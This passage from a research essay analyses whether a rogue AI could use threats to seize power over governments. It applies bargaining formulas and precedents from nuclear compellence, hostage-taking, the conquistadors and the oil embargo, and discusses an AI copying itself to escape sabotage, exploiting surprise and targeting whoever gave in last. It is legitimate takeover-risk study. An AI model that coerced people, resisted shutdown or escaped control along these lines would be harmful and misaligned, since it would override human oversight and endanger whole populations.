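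A simple extension of the decision rule shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each concession costs 1 and leads to another demand of the same size with probability f, while a refusal settles the matter one way or the other. A target that keeps giving in expects to lose

1/(1 − f)

in total. If f is 0.9, the first demand really costs 10 and needs q above 10%. If f is 0.98, it costs 50 and needs q above 50%. With f close to 1, the first slice is almost as hard to get as the whole salami.

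In Sechser's model in *Goliath's Curse*, a challenger that recognises the target's reputation costs can offset them by asking for less or offering something in return, and even a target that cares about its reputation will then give in. But Sechser argues that military strength makes this harder by worsening the information problems between the two sides. His paper is about states, and an AI might be better than a state at estimating what its target cares about. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* similarly say that, in practice, threats are best for deterring an action and promises are best for compelling one. An AI with useful technology to offer could therefore get further than one that had only a weapon.

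The AI's threats can also become less effective as people give in to them, because people have less left to lose. If they have given up 90 of their 100 and D has fallen to 10 as a result, a demand for 1 more works only if q is above 10%, instead of 1% at the start. After they have given up 98, q must be above 50%. By then, though, the AI may have grown strong enough not to need their consent.

Salami tactics therefore work best when people regard each demand as separate, or believe that they could still refuse the next one. Shulman's AI first asks governments not to interfere, which does them little immediate harm but makes the AI harder to refuse later. A government that understood this would weigh those later losses when deciding whether to accept the first demand, for the reason Fearon gives for preventive wars.

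### Many targets

So far this section has considered threats against one target, but an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to coerce many governments. Suppose there are twenty, and each independently has a 95% chance of giving in. The chance that they all give in is 36%. The AI may not need all of them to give in, since a refusal matters only if the refusing state can get in its way. But a single well-armed government might be enough to stop it.

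A refusal is especially awkward if the AI's only weapon would kill everybody. It must then either let the refusal pass, which makes its threat less credible, or punish the nineteen that obeyed along with the one that didn't. Each government's safety depends on what the others do. If A is the chance that all the others comply, a government that otherwise trusts the AI gives in only if

q > C / (AD + (1 − A)C)

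If each of nineteen others has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that they all obey, A, is about 38%. Obeying the demand that takes 30 is then worthwhile only if q, the chance that refusal leads to destruction, is above 53% instead of 30%. For the demand that takes 90, q must be above about 96%.

An AI that could punish one government and spare the rest would be much better placed. Those that obeyed would be safe, and the fate of the one that refused would make the threat more credible to the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that effects of this kind on onlookers can matter to both sides. They give the AI a reason to carry out its first threat even at a loss, and they give the first government a reason to hold out if it thinks that others will follow. (If several AIs could make such threats, obeying one of them might not bring safety from the others.)

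### What an AI could prove

An AI might be able to bind itself in a way that no state can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, supposes that AIs could commit to a "program", a procedure that sets what they will demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. The other side could verify the program, perhaps with interpretability tools, which examine an AI's internal workings. The program can be conditional, so an AI might demand everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree.

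This would come close to the universal means of commitment that Schelling couldn't find. An enemy can't inspect a president's mind to check that he would retaliate. But a verified program could show both that the AI would punish a refusal and that it would spare anyone who complied. That would raise q and a together, which is what a threatener needs according to the formula.

But the post is about two AIs bargaining with each other, and it assumes that all their commitments are fully credible. Humans would have to check the program of a system that might be much cleverer than they are. They'd also have to rule out copies with different instructions and later changes to the program. Inspectors would probably need access to the AI's computers, which an AI in hiding would be very reluctant to give them. Even perfect commitment doesn't guarantee agreement. In the post's example, one AI commits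 to demanding 50% of a resource and the other commits to demanding 70%, so bargaining fails and both do whatever they had committed to do in that case.

Without verification, an AI would probably be harder to trust than a state. Schelling says that a threatener who promises not to demand "a second mile" can hardly prove it in advance, except through a long record of keeping its word. A rogue AI making its first threat has no such record, and people may already have caught it deceiving its makers. It also can't easily use the law to make its promises credible. Schelling explains that the legal right to be sued lets companies make promises that others can rely on. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AIs the same ability, but only for bargains small enough for a court to enforce.

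People might also misread an AI. Payne describes a concept for a self-driving car with cartoon eyes that turn towards pedestrians. The eyes are there only because people judge a driver's intentions by imagining what is in the driver's mind, and if pedestrians were sure the car would stop, they would walk out in front of it. Payne warns against assuming that a military AI thinks in a familiar way. It would weigh the odds differently from a person, and it wouldn't feel fear as people do.

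He thinks this opacity should make everyone pause before provoking such a system. That would help an AI that only wanted to be left alone, but it would be much less useful to one that wanted people to work for it, because they'd be just as unsure what it would do after they obeyed.

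## What does nuclear history show about turning destructive power into control?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, which is the closest thing to a test of whether a monopoly on mass destruction brings control. The historian Michael Gordin dates the monopoly from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Carnegie Council talk, 2010). The United States also had by far the world's largest economy, so on either model it was much better placed to take over than an AI with 0.1% of world output.

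### The American monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of this time. The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an environmental group that tracks nuclear arsenals, gives higher year-end totals.

| Year | Official total | Total yield (megatons) | End-of-year estimate |
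|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

(The two counts probably don't conflict. Each end-of-year estimate lies halfway between the official total for that year and the next, so NRDC may simply have averaged them.)

American leaders first tried to bargain with their nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the bombs first. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, a 1948 draft, quotes a UN commission's admission that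 its majority had failed to win Soviet agreement.

The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme in return for an American promise to disarm later. Some American analysts feared that the American monopoly on the bomb weakened their side in the talks. The United States was tired of war and not aggressive, so other countries already felt fairly safe from it and had little reason to make concessions for more safety.

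Others wanted to use threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should handle very powerful AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell's writing at the time was often closer to an ultimatum. He wanted the Soviet Union to join an international authority, and he thought that if it refused, the West should be ready to fight while only the West had nuclear bombs. That would have been a compellent threat with world government as the demand.

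No American government issued such a threat to the Soviet Union, but in May 1949 a committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, estimated what an atomic attack would do. The committee calculated that the first attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties (Harmon, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). It didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union capitulate or to critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. That many deaths would have been about 1.5% of the population, and roughly a tenth of the number the country had lost in the Second World War without surrendering.

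The Soviet Union could also hit back without a bomb, using its huge army in the middle of Europe. Many of the disputes were about places such as Poland, which mattered more to Stalin than to American voters. In the compliance formula, D was smaller than one might expect from an atomic threat, q was low, and a demand for world government would have made C enormous.

The bomb may even have made Stalin less willing to give way. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that his policy hardened soon after Hiroshima, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, a Times Higher Education review of their book. In 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs and he had none, his forces blockaded West Berlin. His scientists meanwhile kept working on a bomb, which is what a country with a nuclear monopoly would most have wanted to prevent.

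So the nuclear monopoly didn't give the United States control of Soviet policy. This is good evidence that owning such a weapon isn't enough to control another country, but weaker evidence about what a ruthless owner could do with a more powerful one, since nobody has tried that.

### Do nuclear states get their way more often?

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) calls nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". It uses a dataset of demands that states backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that across 210 such threats, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and states without them 32%. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%.

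The 20% is ten successes in 50 attempts. With so few cases, a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But if the weapons made compellence much easier, the figures should show some sign of it.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had reached a different conclusion in 2009. They studied 79 pairs of opponents in 36 international crises that each involved at least one nuclear state. States with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail against opponents without them, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. Matthew Kroenig then studied 52 pairs in 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He called the result "strong and unambiguous" on the political science blog Duck of Minerva and said it held under a wide variety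 of checks.

These studies disagree partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands, whereas the other two count crises. A state can win a crisis just by holding off an attack, which would be a success for deterrence. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) reexamined the cases and found that very few contained a compellent nuclear threat, even an implied one. Such threats appeared in 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's nuclear-state cases, 6% of Beardsley and Asal's and 17% of Kroenig's. Most of the data therefore concern disputes in which a nuclear-armed state made no such threat.

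Researchers also have to decide which state made the demand and what counts as meeting it. In a review for H-Diplo/ISSF *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley objected that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings may depend on which state they label the challenger. Beardsley's example was the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but the Soviet Union had upset the status quo by putting them there.

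A more basic problem is that states choose their demands. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. Both groups succeed half the time, but the strong states get 45% on average and the weak ones 15%. In Fearon's bargaining model, too, a stronger side can demand more. Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates could therefore be accurate without reflecting a large advantage.

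States also choose whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to do so, and they may have harder disputes than other states whatever weapons they own. A bigger dataset wouldn't solve either problem, so we can't tell from the statistics how much coercive power nuclear weapons bring.

### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser instead looked for every case since 1945 in which a nuclear state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or implicitly, to use a nuclear weapon if the demand was refused. They found only ten such threats.

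| Year | Threatener | Target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
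| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop backing cross-border militants | No |

(Britain, France and Egypt did what the threatener wanted, but very likely for other reasons.)

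Three successes in ten is better than the sceptics' language implies, but most of these threats were made for small gains, which matters more for a takeover. The Soviet threats against China are the clearest example. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island, and China then refused to discuss the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao took little notice, because he didn't think the border mattered much to Moscow.

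In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on those sites, and the head of the CIA told reporters about it. This time the Chinese leaders believed that an attack might be days away. They ordered a large-scale evacuation of the big cities, had people dig shelters, and on 7 October agreed to talk. Although the Soviet Union was much stronger, its threat secured only talks. China conceded nothing in them, and the Soviet side made most of the concessions.

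The same month, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for over two weeks to try to end the Vietnam War. He hoped that Moscow would put pressure on North Vietnam, but the attempt failed because nobody understood it. The alert was too limited to look serious, since he wanted to hide it from the American public, and he never clearly linked it to a demand.

Japan is the only target on the list that surrendered outright. After Hiroshima, President Truman threatened more atomic bombings, and most of the Japanese cabinet believed him, but they still couldn't agree to surrender until the emperor intervened. By then Japan was losing a war that had lasted three and a half years, and the Soviet Union had just invaded Manchuria. Historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed. Downes and Glaser think they played a significant part, but Japan's surrender doesn't show that the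 bombs would have forced a country that wasn't already losing to surrender.

Japan's leaders hadn't known that atomic bombs existed, and an AI's threat would probably also come as a surprise. Downes and Glaser argue that a government entering a crisis with a nuclear state has usually taken the weapons into account already. Governments that would give way have done so earlier, and those that remain are determined, which is why the size of the arsenals is a poor predictor of who will win. A surprise threat also reaches governments that would have given way earlier had they known about the weapon, so a large advantage in destructive power should matter more.

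That would give an AI's first threat a better than three-in-ten chance of success. The evidence is very thin, though. Downes and Glaser describe only four of the ten threats as even partly a surprise, and two of those four succeeded.

### What North Korea can prevent, and what it can compel

Deterrence requires far fewer economic resources than control. As Winter-Levy pointed out, the United States can't dominate North Korea despite having an economy about 1,000 times as large. North Korea produces about $30 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output, which is under a third of the share assumed for the small AI. Even if the American economy doubled, North Korea's weapons would still be a strong reason not to invade.

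The Cold War's best-known standard for deterrence didn't include economic parity either. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted the United States to be able to absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. In 1965 he defined that as the loss of a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 his published figures were a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. He also published calculations in which doubling an attack of 400 one-megaton warheads added almost nothing to the damage to industry. Past a certain point, then, a richer country could buy more weapons without making its threat much worse.

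The 1949 stockpile fell far short of that standard, since Harmon's 1.5% is less than a tenth of McNamara's lower figure. This seriously limits what we can learn from the monopoly about an AI that could threaten most of humanity.

North Korea also falls far short of McNamara's standard. A quarter of the American population is about 85 million people, and nobody thinks North Korea could kill that many. It can still deter an invasion because the United States gives up so little by leaving it alone. In the compliance formula, when C is small, even a modest D and a doubtful q are enough. McNamara's standard was for deterring a superpower that might want to win the Cold War outright.

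North Korea has compelled few concessions. In 1994, before it had tested a weapon, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. In 2018 its leader got a meeting with an American president, who then suspended some military exercises with South Korea. A second summit in 2019 ended without an agreement or sanctions relief. North Korea hasn't forced American troops to leave the South. Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrence, so they don't appear among the ten.

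Even the gains it made came mostly from offering to stop or slow its weapons programme. An AI might be able to win concessions by offering similar restraint, but the government that granted them would still be in power.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and Ukraine has none. When President Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences they had never seen, and he soon put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. That September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory.

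Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, in one of those regions, less than two months later. In August 2024 its army crossed into Russia itself. Western governments sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, each after months of hesitation. They didn't send their own armies to fight, and fear of nuclear war was one of the reasons they gave. The threats seem to have deterred direct intervention and slowed the supply of weapons, but they failed to make Ukraine hand over the land or make its allies abandon the country.

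Downes and Glaser don't count any of this among their ten threats. In January 2024, they wrote that Russia might still make a nuclear demand on Ukraine if its position got worse. They thought the demand would be somewhat credible, given how much Putin had at stake, and might win at least limited concessions. But Ukraine had already shown its determination by resisting a nuclear power, and Russia would have to consider a massive response from NATO.

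*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that when both sides have chosen to stay in a crisis, the result depends on what they signal during it, and nobody can predict it from their arsenals. Ukraine is such a case, and so would be a conflict between an AI and a government that had already decided to fight it.

### Why an AI might not be like a nuclear state

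According to Downes and Glaser, Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons might bring leverage if the threatener's conventional forces weren't enough, if the stakes were extremely high, or if using the weapons would harm the threatener much less than usual. They think such conditions are very rare among states, but an AI might meet all three. It may have no army, it may expect people to delete it, and it has no trading partners or allies to lose if it was never part of the world's diplomacy.

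An AI differs from a nuclear state most obviously in its exposure to retaliation, because it may have no cities or territory to lose. The closest nuclear comparison is the United States before 1949, which couldn't be bombed in return and still didn't get what it wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. An AI has nothing equivalent to Europe to protect, although for now it does need large data centres.

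If, as Shulman suggested, an AI wouldn't mind losing most of its copies, its threats would be easier to believe and it would be harder to frighten in return.

Other people's opinions also restrain human leaders. Since 1945 a taboo has grown up against using nuclear weapons, and a leader who broke it would face outrage at home and abroad. An AI wouldn't answer to voters or generals, so it would lack this restraint, but it would also lack one way to make its threats credible. Opponents have more reason to believe a president's public threat because they know that backing down may hurt the president politically, while an AI could back down without that harm.

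The last difference is that an AI with no use for people would have much less reason to bargain. The states on Downes and Glaser's list wanted something from a government or population that would still exist afterwards. Truman wanted Japan to surrender, and the Soviet leaders wanted Chinese officials to negotiate.

Some differences from the nuclear cases favour the humans. Everyone knew that the superpowers had bombs because the tests had shown it, but an AI would have to prove that its weapon worked, possibly by using it. Its demand would also be far larger than most of those in the table, and governments facing permanent subjection might resist as stubbornly as Ukraine has.

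For these reasons, the 30% success rate is not a reliable estimate for threats made by an AI. The nuclear record is a poor guide to whether people would believe an AI's threat. It is more useful for judging what a threat can achieve once people believe it, and the Chinese case suggests that people can fear a threat without obeying it.

### Threatening the AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI development. They expect that if one state seemed about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept that state's dominance. Rivals would have reason to do this even if they expected the builders to lose control of the AI, because an escaped AI would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured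 destruction.

The rivals' options escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to this situation, because big AI projects are easy to find and very hard to protect. They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

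Despite its name, MAIM is a threat to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack. Even if the threat fails to deter the rival, carrying it out still achieves something, since a wrecked project can't produce a superintelligence. This makes the threat easier to believe than most nuclear threats. MAIM combines a coercive threat with a small disabling strike.

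Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation object that the punishment may be no worse than complying. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage the work. C and D are then equal in the compliance formula, so q would have to be above 100%. A state in that position might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Its rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all at letting AIs design their successors with almost no human involvement. The state could then comply by giving up those methods and keeping the rest of its programme, which lowers C. Protecting a project against sabotage would also take money and time, and if the state ignored each warning, its rivals could move on to harsher measures,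 which raises D. This answers the objection if the rivals are willing to go that far, but the harsher measures bring back the danger of war between nuclear powers.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

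MAIM would probably work best against an AI that still runs in only a few enormous buildings, which is also the kind least able to risk an attack. But the threat is directed at the governments and companies in charge, and a misaligned AI inside the project might respond differently than they would. If it learned that a rival state was about to wreck its data centre, it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or to act before it was ready.

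## What do hostage-taking and economic blackmail show?

A hostage-taker must capture people and keep holding them, whereas a nuclear power can threaten people without guarding them. Somebody has to feed the captives, watch the doors and keep the police out, so taking hostages requires a small amount of sustained control before any bargaining starts. Hostages are also useful only while alive, so a kidnapper who kills his only captive has nothing left to trade, and the police no longer have a reason to hold back. If he has fifty captives, he can kill one and still have forty-nine, which makes his threat easier to believe.

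Hostage-takers can hold people for a long time without achieving much. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and demanded that the United States hand over the deposed Shah. Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days and never got him. It did get a promise that the United States wouldn't interfere in its affairs. The United States also released about $8 billion of Iranian assets, but it had frozen them in response to the seizure.

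An AI that held the world hostage, as in Carl Shulman's scenario, wouldn't have to guard anyone, but its hostages would be free to search for its computers.

### To bargain or not

Governments often say they will never negotiate with hostage-takers, reasoning that hostage-takers who believe this will see nothing to gain and stop. The economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler examined this policy in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988). In their model, as *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) explains it, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage mission is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a successful seizure with concessions, or a successful seizure without them.

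Let s be the chance that the terrorists manage to seize hostages, and g the chance that the government then gives in. Let W be the value to them of winning their demands, N the value of holding hostages but getting nothing, and L the value of a failed mission. They attack if

s[gW + (1 − g)N] + (1 − s)L > 0

Suppose s is 0.8, W is 10, N is −5 and L is −10. The terrorists then attack only if they think the government is more than 50% likely to give in, so a believable refusal stops them. If they value publicity enough to raise N to 3, they attack even if they are certain to get no concessions. Better protection that cuts s to 0.4 stops them in either case, even if the government is certain to give in.

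The government's pledge also has a weakness, because the government makes it without knowing who the hostages will be. If giving in would do the government 20 units of harm, and refusing would do 10 when the captive is one official but 100 when the captives are a school full of children, it will want to keep its pledge for the official and break it for the children. The United States and Israel both had a policy of not negotiating, but Sandler and Arce point out that the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

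For a policy of refusing concessions to work, terrorists must believe the government's pledge and have nothing to gain except concessions. The government must also know the consequences of refusing in advance, and spend enough on protection to prevent successful seizures. Sandler and Arce doubt each of these conditions. They suggest that a government could keep its pledge only if something, such as a constitutional amendment, punished it for conceding or took away the choice.

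A government would be under far more pressure to break a pledge never to bargain with a rogue AI than one never to bargain with human hostage-takers, because the hostages might include everyone it represents. Giving in would also be far worse than releasing some prisoners, so it isn't obvious whether the government would keep its pledge. But an AI would have good reason to doubt a pledge made before the threat existed.

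### Seizing people and winning demands

*Hostage Taking* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2009) measures the success of a hostage mission in two ways. A mission is a logistical success if the terrorists apparently completed it as planned, and a negotiation success if they received some of their initial demands. Logistical success depends on the terrorists' resources and how vulnerable the target is. Negotiation success depends on bargaining strength, including how many hostages they hold and how long the incident lasts. Longer incidents tend to favour the hostage-takers, which suggests that the ability to keep control of hostages matters as well as the ability to seize them.

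Most hostage-takers get none of what they want. *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) used ITERATE, a dataset of international terrorism, to study 1,448 kidnappings, skyjackings and sieges between 1978 and 2005. On average, somebody negotiated in about 33% of cases, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in 16%. These are averages across countries and years, so a country with one kidnapping in a year counts as much as a country with twenty.

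Money seems easier to get than political concessions. Sandler and two colleagues found 42 incidents from 1968 to 1977 in which terrorists demanded a ransom and the outcome was known, and somebody paid in 22 of them (52%). Attackers who seized embassies in the 1970s demanded the release of prisoners in 26 cases, and governments met that demand fully in two and partly in three (19% in total). The samples are small and cover different kinds of incident, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The gap is plausible, though, because a family or a company can pay a ransom quietly, while a government that frees prisoners has to overrule its own courts in public. Gaibulloev and Sandler also found that demanding money makes success more likely in kidnappings. An AI that wanted power would be making political demands much larger than the release of prisoners.

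Some hostage-takers end up freeing their captives and dropping their demands in return for safe passage, which researchers call the "Bangkok solution." In these cases, holding hostages deters the police but doesn't force anyone to do anything beyond granting safe passage.

Two studies suggest that giving in encourages more hostage-taking. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57% more in 1978–2013. Arin and colleagues also found that negotiating was followed by more terrorism of the same kind. They say that unsuccessful negotiations are even worse than successful ones, because a 1% rise in the negotiation rate increases their index of terrorism by 0.72%, compared with 0.37% for the success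 rate.

That comparison is misleading because the negotiation rate is, on average, about twice the success rate, so a 1% increase in the negotiation rate is about twice as large as a 1% increase in the success rate. An extra percentage point of either has almost the same estimated effect. Another test supports their argument better, because the success rate stopped mattering once they included both rates. Their monthly data for individual countries were mixed. Terrorism rose after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

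New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* found, by contrast, that kidnappers didn't seem to take citizens of ransom-paying countries disproportionately often. But once captured, those citizens were much more likely to be freed. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

The two findings can both be true. Kidnappers may seize whichever foreigners they can reach, so that one government's ransom funds the kidnapping of another country's citizens, although Arin and colleagues looked for such cross-border effects and found no clear evidence of them. An AI that could choose its targets precisely would have more reason than a kidnapper to go back to whoever gave in last time.

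These studies all concern governments that survive the incident and can change their policy before the next one. *Introducing Transnational Terrorist Hostage Event (TTHE) Data Set, 1978 to 2018* (Kim, George and Sandler, 2021) presents the newest dataset in this line of work, with 1,974 incidents. Researchers can learn a lot from it about repeated bargaining over ransoms and prisoners. But a government's reputation for toughness is useless after a successful AI takeover, because there won't be a next incident, so the main reason for refusing to pay kidnappers wouldn't apply to a demand for total surrender.

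### One threat, several governments

When a terrorist group threatens several countries, each would like the others to deal with it. Sandler and Arce give an example with two players, the United States and the European Union. Each attack on the terrorists gives both players 4, but the attacker loses 6. If only one attacks, it ends up with −2 and the other with 4. If both attack, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each does better by not attacking, whatever the other does, so neither attacks, although both would gain if they attacked together.

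The result changes if doing nothing is disastrous. If each side gets less than −2 when nobody acts, each would rather attack alone than let the threat stand, though each still hopes the other will act. A government that recognised an AI takeover in progress would presumably be in this position. A government that saw only a limited demand, and expected a modest loss from it, would be in the earlier case.

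A country can also make a separate deal with terrorists. Sandler and Arce describe cases in which a host government lets terrorists operate freely as long as they don't hurt its people, which undoes other countries' efforts against them. This resembles the deals that Shulman imagines between an AI and governments that are behind in the AI race. Each government may benefit from its own deal but be harmed by the deals that others make.

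Terrorists trying to frighten a government also have to decide how much of their resources to use in the first attack. In a later model by Lapan and Sandler, the government doesn't know whether the group is strong or weak, and it surrenders if the first attacks exceed some threshold. A weak group can therefore bluff by using most of its resources at once, but if the government doesn't surrender, the group has little left. If the government knew the group was strong enough to win eventually, it would do best to concede immediately and avoid the damage. An AI with a small stock of weapons would also have to choose between using them to show its strength and saving them for later.

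### Capturing an emperor

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can conquer a much larger society even without a huge technological lead. His first two cases are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. In both, a few hundred men captured an emperor and tried to rule through him.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. That November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma, and according to Spanish accounts he took Moctezuma captive within about a week. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés controlled Moctezuma so early. The story suited the Spaniards because it let them describe the later war as a rebellion. If the accounts are right, the capture gave Cortés gold, information about the empire, and about six months of relative safety inside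 a city he couldn't have taken by force.

Holding Moctezuma hostage didn't give Cortés the empire. In May 1520, while Cortés was away fighting a rival Spanish expedition, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose up. Cortés came back and had Moctezuma appeal for calm, but the people no longer obeyed Moctezuma and turned to his brother Cuitláhuac. Moctezuma died soon afterwards. Accounts differ on whether he was killed by stones from the crowd or by the Spaniards. The Spaniards fled the city at night and lost several hundred men.

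Cortés took the city in August 1521, after a siege of about three months. By then he had tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox, which had arrived with the rival expedition, had swept through the city and killed Cuitláhuac. The conquest took more than two years, and most of it came after the hostage died.

Francisco Pizarro gained more from his hostage. In November 1532, he and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, with Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands nearby. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his subjects obeyed them. His generals mostly held off attacking while he was alive. He offered to fill a room with gold as ransom, and Spanish reinforcements arrived while his subjects brought the treasure from across the empire. Pizarro took the ransom but had Atahualpa executed in 1533, despite having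 promised him safety.

Pizarro also had help. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters joined the Spaniards, as did peoples the Incas had conquered. The Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, a year after Cajamarca and installed Manco Inca as emperor. In 1536 he rebelled and besieged them there for months. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572, when the Spaniards eliminated the last independent Inca state, 40 years after capturing Atahualpa.

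Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. If epidemics were a major cause of these conquests, we can learn less from them about what cleverness and slightly better weapons can do. An epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have reached Peru before Pizarro did. It killed the previous emperor and helped to set off the civil war.

Kokotajlo replied that disease helped but wasn't essential, because Europeans also conquered places where they had no such advantage. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 without an epidemic. But Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

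This is a reasonable answer to the claim that conquest always needed disease. But the Portuguese case is a weaker precedent for takeover, because Afonso captured ports and taxed trade but didn't rule India. The timing in Mexico supports both men's arguments. Cortés reached the capital and seized its ruler before smallpox arrived, but he conquered the city only afterward.

The captures worked because so much authority rested with one man, and they stopped working once people obeyed someone else. A modern government has a line of succession and many officials who could refuse an order from a captive president. An AI would probably get more from threatening a population, which can't be replaced the way a leader can. Still, Kokotajlo is right that the conquistadors' own resources were tiny. Pizarro's 168 men were about 0.002% of an empire of perhaps ten million people. The conquistadors won by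 adding other people's armies to their own, and they needed those armies for years.

### Threatening an economy

Someone making a threat can also withhold something people need. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers announced that they would cut production every month until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. They also banned oil sales to the United States and a few other countries.

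The embargo cost the producers very little. The oil price roughly quadrupled within three months, partly because the wider group of oil exporters raised its prices at the same time. A producer that sells 10% less oil at four times the price earns 3.6 times as much. The producers' threat was very easy to believe because they profited from carrying it out, which is rare.

The producers got some governments to change their public positions. The members of the European Economic Community called on Israel to end the occupation, and Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, also moved towards the Arab position. The United States kept supporting Israel, though the embargo gave it another reason to work for a settlement. In January 1974 Israel agreed to pull back from the Suez Canal, and in March the producers lifted the embargo on the United States, although Israel still held most of the occupied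 land. Importers then built up emergency stocks and looked for oil elsewhere, so the same threat would have been weaker a second time.

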